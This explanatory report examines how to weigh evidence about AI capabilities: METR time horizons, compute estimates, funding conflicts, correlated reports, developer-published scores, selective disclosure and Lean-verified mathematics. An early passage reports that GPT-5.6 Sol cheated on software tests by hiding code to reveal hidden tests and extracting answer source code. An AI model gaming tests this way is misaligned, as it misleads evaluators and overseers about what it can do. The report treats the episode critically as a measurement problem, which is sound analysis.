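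The relief was short, because Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month and, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Then came Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon METR reported as "at least 16 hours". Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* explains, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The "at least" reflects the limits of the tests, which stop being informative at roughly 16 hours, and the interval around the estimate goes down to 8.5 hours.

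Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon harder to measure. In some tasks the model concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, which is so wide because several of the longest tasks lose their data (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). METR considered none of the three estimates robust but still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, so that judgement must rest on more than the time horizon.

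On 20 November 2026, METR released a new version with much longer tasks, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), relying on the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure is plausible, since at that rate a horizon of 17.4 hours in April would reach 40 hours in a little over four months. "At least 16 hours" is therefore out of date as the state of the art.

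The update also tries to cover work that software can't grade. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" it a year earlier. This is progress, but a doubling time can't be calculated from a few verbal grades.

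The long horizons may not carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours or less, which is less than a tenth of a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that charts like METR's badly mislead people about what AI can do now.

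METR itself had warned of much of this. It expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. The people it times also start each task without background knowledge, like new hires, so they take longer than employees who know the project, as OpenAI's staff do. Both results can therefore be right, and it is a mistake to treat a working week on METR's tasks as a working week of someone's job.

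Witkin makes a different complaint, that METR timed too few people and that they were unrepresentative. This affects the chart's level more than its slope. If every human time were double the true value, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. Unrealistic tasks are the more serious problem, because models may be improving faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones. Naam argues that they are, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

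### Estimates of what companies keep secret

Some figures from outside organisations are estimates rather than measurements. Companies rarely publish their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so outsiders infer it from other information. A common method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the fraction of that speed the company achieved and the length of the training run. Errors in these inputs compound. If each of the four is typically off by a factor of two, independently of the others, the result is typically off by a factor of four.

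There is evidence of an error shared by all the estimates, which would not cancel out over many models as independent errors tend to. In his December 2026 post, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. IT之家 reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far fewer. Kaplan can see the real figures, although a company also looks good if it seems to achieve more with less compute. His remark covers only Anthropic's models, so it doesn't show that estimates for Google or OpenAI are too high, but those estimates come from similar methods and should therefore have wider margins of error.

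Errors of this kind affect other findings. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* combines METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates and finds that task length grows as compute to the power 0.694, or about fivefold for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose compute appears to have grown a thousandfold over some period, but the estimate for the newest model is twice the true figure. The true growth is then 500-fold, the exponent rises to about 0.77, and a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to an almost sixfold increase in task length.

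The same errors can affect lawmakers, because the EU's AI Act and other rules use thresholds of training compute. Epoch AI has projected how many models will exceed such thresholds, with 80% intervals that reflect uncertainty about hardware prices, the length of training runs and how companies divide compute among models. Intervals based on those three inputs would not account for a general overestimate of the compute used to train existing models.

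By contrast, this error does not affect Epoch AI's capability scores, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calculates from benchmark results without assuming anything about how capability depends on compute. The paper's estimates of how fast training is becoming more efficient do need compute figures, and overestimating the compute used for recent models makes progress in efficiency look slower than it is.

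### Money and the choice of topic

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, became the best-known case of a conflict of interest in this field. OpenAI paid for the problems and had access to most of them, with their solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, as OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, several times the previous record. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI later said it should have been more open, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI did, but readers cannot check a verbal promise, and those who saw the score before the disclosure did not know about the conflict of interest. Epoch AI later published a much lower score, about 10%, for the version of o3 that OpenAI released, so the funding did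 not stop it from reporting a result unfavorable to OpenAI.

METR takes no money from AI companies. It is funded mainly by private philanthropy, though the companies give it free computing credits, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports. METR has disclosed that these credits and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a building with some employees of AI companies, and some people on one project had close personal relationships with company staff, according to NPR. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Accenture's position is more awkward because in September 2026 the consulting firm became an evaluator inside Anthropic while another part of its business was promoting Anthropic's products.

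That month, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies:

1. They are independent, with full editorial control, no other significant business with the companies and no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
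3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to temporary redactions for a short list of reasons such as security and privacy.
4. They have protection from retaliation, including funding that survives an unflattering report.
5. Their access matches that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

Some of the signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain from more work of this kind, but readers can still use the conditions as a checklist. Accenture's other business with Anthropic appears to conflict with the first condition, as does OpenAI's right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The redactions in METR's spring project went well beyond what the third condition would allow.

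Funding and mission also affect which questions get answered. METR prioritizes tests relevant to the risks of AI acting autonomously, and has also timed programmers working with and without AI and investigated how AI affects research inside Anthropic. The AI Security Institute concentrates on national security matters, including hacking, chemistry and biology. As a result, there is far more evidence about whether AI can find a flaw in a program than about whether it can teach a child to read. Someone estimating what AI can do in a neglected field should start with a wide range instead of using the time horizon for software.

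### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a developer's system card reports a score. A research group enters it in a database, a think tank cites the database, a newspaper quotes the think tank, and a government paper cites the newspaper. A reader now has five documents that agree, all based on the same test.

Press coverage of METR's November update shows how several reports can rest on one source. Newsroom America says it based its overview on two articles, both of which summarize the same MIT Technology Review article about METR's post. Copying can also spread mistakes. Newsroom America and Faisal both write that METR's original chart showed task lengths doubling about every four months, but METR's first paper, in March 2025, gave about seven months, and four is a later estimate. Because they make the same mistake, the two reports probably share a source.

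A standard formula shows how much such reports are worth together. Let each of n reports have an error with variance σ², and let any two of the errors have correlation r. If some of the error comes from a shared source and the rest is each report's own, r is the shared fraction of the variance. The average of the n reports then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m fully independent reports would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent reports:

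m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For five reports with a correlation of 0.8, m is 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more reports hardly helps, since m can't exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here. Two tests with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 1.7, which is more than any number of reports that draw on the same system card.

Nobody publishes the value of r, so readers have to estimate it from how the reports were produced. A rough estimate is often enough. Five reports count as about 1.7 if r is 0.5 and about 1.1 if it is 0.9, so treating them as five would be a bad mistake in either case.

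Tests run by different people can be correlated too. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide it had written for third-party assessors. If several evaluators follow the same guide and it fails to bring out one of the model's abilities, they will all underestimate the model. The correlation is lower when evaluators build their own scaffolds and write their own tasks.

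## What developers publish about their own models

Many of the scores that think tanks and newspapers repeat come from the developers, who choose the tests and settings and benefit when their models look good. A reader therefore has to ask whether each figure is accurate and whether the published figures fairly represent everything the company measured. Outsiders can check accuracy by rerunning the published tests, but this will not reveal tests the company ran and left out.

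### Are the scores accurate?

Epoch AI compared published scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For each of eight developers, it used the best model it had also tested itself. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in Epoch AI's score.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
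|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

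None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. The comparison makes large exaggerations unlikely, but it could easily have missed small ones. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a published score must be off by about 5.3 points for the difference to be significant. If every company had added three points to its score, each test would have had roughly a one in five chance of detecting the change.

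Pooling the models gives a more sensitive test. Mistral is excluded because it published no score of its own, and Epoch AI used a third-party score that Mistral had endorsed. For six of the remaining seven models, the company's score is higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. The standard error of that average is the square root of the sum of the seven squared standard errors, divided by seven, which is about 1.0. The 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 3.1 points, so the data are compatible with no inflation and with inflation of three points. If each company's score were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch AI's, six or more of the seven would be above it about 6% of the time.

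This rough calculation treats the companies' scores as exact and may overstate the noise. A standard error of two or three points is about what a test of only 198 questions would produce. If the error comes from the choice of questions, it would mostly cancel out, because both sides used the same ones, and a small upward tilt would be more credible than the interval suggests.

Even if developers' scores do favor their own models, the developers need not be dishonest. A company knows which settings suit its model, and a score obtained with those settings is closer to what the model can do. Epoch AI found no evidence of the dubious practice of raising a score by letting the model answer each question many times and reporting the majority answer. But it acknowledges that it would not have caught a bias in its own method.

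A difference of a point or two on GPQA Diamond hardly matters when estimating what AI can do, given that two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The more serious limitation is that GPQA Diamond is public and cheap to rerun, so a company that exaggerated its score would soon be caught. Companies face no such check on private benchmarks or unreleased models, so the comparison is weak evidence about those. It also covers only models released up to 2025.

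An accurate score can still mislead readers about the released product. OpenAI and Epoch AI reported very different FrontierMath scores for o3. Both could be right, because Epoch AI tested the released version and OpenAI may have tested a different one.

### Settings that nobody reports

Reruns like Epoch AI's are rare. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks from company publications, leaderboards and independent test runs. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

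They also looked at whether anyone could repeat the tests. Their minimum for an ordinary benchmark is two settings, the temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) and the maximum length of the answer. For tests in which the model acts as an agent, they add the evaluation plan and its limits. At least one of these items was missing for 96.5% of the results, counting each combination of model, benchmark and scoring rule as one result. For 180 combinations that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries had 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, and the outsiders' entries had 16.6%.

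The zero may somewhat understate what companies disclosed, because the comparison covers only the settings that reached the database. Some of the outsiders' results come from standard testing software that logs its settings automatically, while a company may state a setting somewhere in a long document where the collectors missed it. Still, someone who wants to rerun a company's test would have to find those settings, and the outsiders' 16.6% is also poor.

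Where several organisations did report the same measurement, they often disagreed. Among 181 such groups of results, 94 contained scores more than 5% apart. Reuel and colleagues apply that threshold without allowing for chance. Two independent scores with a standard error of 2.7 points each would differ by more than five points about one time in five, so chance could explain some of the disagreements, but probably not disagreement in half the groups. Different configurations are the most likely cause of the rest. The paper's rate falls to 7.2% when it counts all combinations with more than one reporting party. These findings are compatible with the close agreement on GPQA Diamond, a short multiple-choice test with little in the configuration to vary.

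Results that only the developer reports are most common on agentic benchmarks (15.1%) and rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%). That is unfortunate, because agentic tests have the most settings, and much of the current debate over what AI can do concerns long agentic tasks.

### What the biology tests left out

A missing setting makes a score hard to repeat, and other omissions make it hard to interpret, even for a reader who fully trusts the number. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three system cards from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. The cards covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

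Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one card, including eight that were met in full. No card met the other seven. Cards met fewer criteria for any single test. OpenAI's card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's best result was 5 of 19.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks the model to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a format with one correct choice per question and reported in its system card that o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later ran both models in a harder format that requires picking every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI's figures were accurate, but the easier format had hidden a real gain in a dangerous ability. SecureBio's recommended format came out only after the system card, so OpenAI can't be accused of ignoring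 it. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier version might have reached its ceiling, just as it explained a change of format for another test in the same card.

Google's card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added published scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken the virology test in a harder format, which favors the model, but the comparison still changes how one reads the card. Anthropic's card included a private 33-question test on biological weapons but gave no example questions, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

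Two of the unmet criteria matter most for weighing this kind of evidence. No card described the elicitation in full, so readers can't tell how far below the model's capability a low score might be. No card stated concretely which results would have led the company to the opposite conclusion, either. A test is not evidence of safety if the company would have called its model safe whatever the result. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual benchmarks, but it didn't explain how they would combine into a verdict.

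Reed and colleagues chose three of the more detailed cards, so the average card at the time was probably worse. They helped write STREAM, which did not exist when the companies published their cards. They acknowledge that reasonable people could grade the cards differently, and they say the cards seem to be getting more detailed.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, including data, computing power, use and monitoring. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, which introduced new criteria in 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The change of companies can't explain why Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, though the new criteria might explain part of it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure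 depends mainly on how much each company chooses to care about it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. If so, a reader should judge each company's record separately and expect it to change.

### The best of several attempts

Choosing which scores to publish can distort results even when a company reports every setting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Some companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

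The effect is easy to calculate in the simplest case, where all the versions are equally good and each score has a normally distributed chance error with standard error σ. The best of three scores will then be too high by 0.85σ on average, the best of ten by 1.54σ and the best of 27 by 2.0σ. If σ is 10 rating points, the best of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. In practice the versions differ, so part of the top version's lead is real, but a reader who sees only its score can't tell how much.

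Companies sometimes disclose this kind of selection. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* presents the company's answers to a set of research problems in mathematics. OpenAI states there that people picked some of the answers as the best of a few attempts, and that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation. Answers picked this way show that the model can solve the problems, but not how often it does. The people picking them also had to be able to recognise a good proof.

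### Useful skills and dangerous skills

Companies want high scores on skills that customers pay for. They now also compete on mathematics, even though few customers need research-level proofs. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have used solutions to famous problems to market their smartest models.

With dangerous skills, the incentive is usually reversed. A high score on a test of virology or hacking can oblige a company, under its own safety policy, to add safeguards or delay a release, and it prompts questions from governments. This incentive can affect the results without anyone falsifying them. If a team spends two months finding the best scaffold for a coding benchmark and two days on the virology test, the virology score is likely to understate the model's ability by more than the coding score does.

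The weight a developer's figures deserve depends on what they show. If a developer reports that its model outperforms experts at something dangerous, the finding is fairly strong evidence because it goes against the developer's own interest. A report that the model can't do something dangerous is much weaker evidence unless the developer describes a serious effort to elicit the capability. For useful skills, readers should expect developers to publish the tests that flatter their models, and wonder what the other tests showed.

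These incentives can be more complicated. A company may also gain from looking formidable, or from showing that it takes danger seriously. Some skills are both useful and dangerous. A model that finds software flaws is valuable to people who defend networks, but alarming to anyone worried about attackers. AI research is perhaps the most awkward example, because investors like to hear that models speed up a company's research, while the company's safety policy may treat the same ability as a warning sign.

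### Sixteen employees and a miscounted answer

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

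METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey in detail, because Anthropic shared the questions with METR in confidence. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have chosen the same answer, so the survey could not separate a negligible risk from a large one. METR suggests adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write any percentage.

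The wording was also biased towards low answers. Employees read in the title and opening line that the survey would help to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But even without pressure, the follow-up could only lower the estimate, because Anthropic did not contact the people who gave lower answers, who might also have misread the question.

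One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the threshold had not been met. METR points out that 15 of the 16 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. A single answer out of 16 doesn't change the result much, but no reader of the public report could have found the mistake, because the report gave only the summary. The mistake shows the practical value of evidence transparency, which means that a company publishes enough of its underlying evidence for readers to judge the conclusion themselves.

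METR objected to the argument as well as the data. Ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI research, which could still happen if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields. METR finds this plausible but thinks Anthropic should have argued for it explicitly.

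METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the risk report. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported this conclusion, and people had used the model publicly for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

The review thus separates two questions that readers easily confuse: whether a conclusion is right, and whether the document supporting it gives much reason to believe it. Someone who had already read METR's test results should have learned little from the survey. The agreement also covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models, so readers could not extend it to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that METR explicitly excluded.

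### Proofs that anyone can check

Some published results require much less trust from readers than a survey does. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

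Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) explains why this works. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step against basic rules of logic. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The kernel applies the same rules whether a proof comes from a professor or from a company with a commercial interest in the result. It can also check proofs that no person could read. In November, the nonprofit that develops Lean checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines long, that an Anthropic researcher had found with Claude. The next day, the nonprofit announced that it had full confidence in the proof.

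People still have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they care about. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The Lean proof is valid, but checking it does not verify the proof in the paper.

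The manuscripts without Lean proofs are more like ordinary preprints. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within a day and revised 14 others. It withdrew the three because a sign error had broken the argument in one and the other two depended on it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that none of the three had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the unchecked proofs to be right or repairable.

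A Lean proof establishes that a theorem is true but doesn't show how the model found the proof. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company released neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). Sutherland advises treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. The proofs therefore set a firm lower bound on what some system inside OpenAI could do by October 2026, but readers have only the company's word for how easily it did so.

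The success rate needs even more trust. OpenAI put about 4,000 problems to the model. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but that figure is less solid than it looks:

- Some of the 372 are progress on a problem rather than a solution, and leaving them out would lower the rate.
- The manuscripts are the results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026), so the model may have solved other, duller problems, and counting them would raise it.
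- OpenAI has not published the problems that the model failed to solve, so nobody outside can tell how hard the 4,000 were or how the company chose them.

Mistakes in the proofs matter much less here. Suppose 58% of the families lack a Lean proof and one in twenty of those is wrong beyond repair. That would remove about 11 families and lower the rate from 9.3% to 9.0%. Choosing a different 4,000 problems could easily change the rate by far more.

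The three-hour average has a similar weakness because it leaves out failed attempts. If every failed attempt took just as long, the model worked for 12,000 hours to produce 372 families, or about 32 hours each. That is still very little time for research mathematics, but roughly ten times the advertised figure.

OpenAI had disclosed less two months earlier. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented "a selection of ten results", each with a Lean proof, and put the total cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000. It did not mention that the company had tried other major problems without success. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, disclosed that separately, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026). Ten checked successes set the same lower bound on what the model can do whether the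 company tried 12 problems or 1,200, but without knowing how many it tried, readers can't estimate the model's chance of solving the next one.

Reporting the failures is feasible. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google system, on 67 problems and reported the result for each, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on 8. The 34% improvement rate does not show that AlphaEvolve is better than OpenAI's model, because the problems were different and the improvements were small. But readers can look up all 67 problems to see what the rate is based on.

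Another remedy is to let someone other than the developer choose the problems. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model in the second round of First Proof got six or seven of ten research problems basically right. With so few problems, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. But statistics can at least quantify that uncertainty, and more problems would reduce it. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish its thousands of failures for much the same reason. With the full list, mathematicians could work out the success rate for each field and try the failed problems on the next model.

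## What can be inferred from a developer's silence

OpenAI gave the total, so readers know that its model failed on thousands of mathematics problems. Developers usually publish some results without such a number, and outsiders cannot tell whether they have others. In 1981, two economists worked out the conditions under which people can infer a hidden result from silence. AI companies meet few of those conditions, so their silence is often weak evidence, though a reader can estimate how weak it is.

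### Boxes of apples

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague but cannot lie. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a seller who gives no number has an empty box. A seller who expects buyers to think this way does best by stating the true number.

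A seller with 100 apples has every reason to announce it, so buyers can infer that a silent seller has at most 99. A seller with 99 then has the same reason to speak up, and so on down to zero. Economists call this unravelling. The result is fairly obvious when many sellers compete, since the good ones want to stand out. Grossman showed that it also holds for a monopolist with a new product that buyers know little about.

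*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but not misstate them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything missing is as bad as it could be, so the salesman reveals everything.

Applied literally to AI, the argument implies that a model scores zero on every benchmark missing from its system card. Nobody believes that, so at least one premise must be wrong.

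### How well the premises fit AI companies

Grossman's buyers can check what the seller tells them at no cost. He contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague. A released model's score on a public benchmark is like the diamond's weight, because anyone can rerun the test. Claims about unreleased models and private tests are much harder to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Outside evaluators can check only some of these claims, because their access and time are limited. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls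 for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. When nobody can check a claim, companies with weak models can make it too, so a company with a strong model gains less by speaking.

For silence to suggest a poor result, disclosure also has to be free. Printing one more score in a system card costs almost nothing, but the score may help competitors. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. A company may keep such a result secret even if it is excellent, so readers can't tell its silence from that of a company with a poor result.

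The premise that the audience knows the seller has the information fits AI companies worst. Milgrom goes further and assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no outsider can do with an AI company. As *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) explains, the companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing and what becomes public. Tests also take time and money, so a company may not have run a given test.

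Public commitments help a little in interpreting a developer's silence. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document that included a pledge to monitor their systems' capabilities, NPR reported. The pledge is voluntary and doesn't show which tests the companies ran, but it makes it more likely that each has some results on dangerous skills.

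### When the result may not exist

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) adapted the theory to cases where the audience does not know whether a result exists. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. Silence is still evidence against the company, but it no longer proves that the company has the worst possible result.

Suppose that 30% of results on some test are unfavourable, and that a company always publishes favourable results and never publishes unfavourable ones. Let q be the probability that it ran the test. Readers hear nothing if the company did not run the test, which has probability 1 − q, or if it ran the test and got an unfavourable result, which has probability 0.3q. Together these make 1 − 0.7q. An unfavourable result always leads to silence, so by Bayes' rule

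P(unfavourable, given silence) = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7q).

Here "unfavourable" covers both a result the company has and one it would have got if it had run the test. The chance that the company has an unfavourable result and is hiding it is smaller, 0.3q / (1 − 0.7q).

| Chance that the company ran the test | Chance of an unfavourable result, given silence | Chance that the company is hiding one |
|---|---|---|
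| 20% | 35% | 7% |
| 50% | 46% | 23% |
| 80% | 68% | 55% |
| 95% | 90% | 85% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Silence raises the estimated chance of an unfavourable result from 30% to 68% if the company probably ran the test, but barely changes it if the company probably didn't. The last row is Grossman's case. A redaction is closer to it than ordinary silence is, because readers at least know that the material exists.

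The calculation for the middle column depends only on how often a company with a strong model would have tested it and published the score. A company that expects a poor score may never run the test, but this doesn't change the result, because a weak model leads to silence whether or not the company tests it. Readers can therefore ask whether the company would have told them if the model were good at the task.

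A company that reported a test for its previous model has often run it on the new one too, because it already has the software and readers expect the number. If the probability that it ran the test, q, is 95%, silence implies a 90% chance of an unfavourable result. But companies also drop benchmarks that have become too easy to be impressive. If a company would publish only 70% of its favourable results for that reason, the chance of an unfavourable result falls to 56%.

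A developer's silence about test results is more suspicious months after a release than on the day itself. On release day, many tests may still be unfinished, but six months later, a company that sells a model for medical work has probably tested it on medical questions.

### Strengths, dangers and secrets

All of this assumes that a company wants to publish high scores, which is not true of every subject. The general rule is

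odds that the model is strong, after silence = odds before × P(silence if strong) / P(silence if weak).

The table applies it to a model that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The publication rates are invented and include the chance that the company runs the test at all.

| Subject | Company publishes if the model is strong | Company publishes if it is weak | Chance that the model is strong, given silence |
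|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial benchmark | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| A dangerous skill | 30% | 60% | 64% |
| An unreleased model | 5% | 5% | 50% |

For a commercial benchmark such as coding, the apple seller's logic roughly applies, and silence suggests weakness.

A developer's silence about a dangerous skill may suggest that its model is strong in that skill, since companies usually have more to gain from publishing a low score than a high one. This inference is weaker than the one about coding, because the incentives are sometimes mixed and a responsible company may withhold details of a dangerous result to prevent misuse. With other plausible publication rates, the 64% could easily drop below 50%.

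Companies say little about unreleased models, whether the models are excellent or disappointing, because any detail could help a competitor. If they are equally likely to publish results in either case, their silence is not evidence of a secret breakthrough or of stalled progress.

A company sometimes cannot be sure whether its audience wants to hear something, such as a high hacking score. Bond and Zeng (2018) study silence in such situations. They also cite research finding that restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while restaurants with somewhat lower ratings did, to stand out from those below them. An AI company with an established lead may likewise feel no need to publish another score. Silence about a commercial skill is therefore better evidence of weakness in a company that is trying to catch up than in one that leads.

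### People are too trusting

Unravelling also requires an audience that draws the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in laboratory experiments where a sender could disclose or withhold private information and a receiver had to act on whatever they were given. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts for a company that thinks it can get away with silence. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

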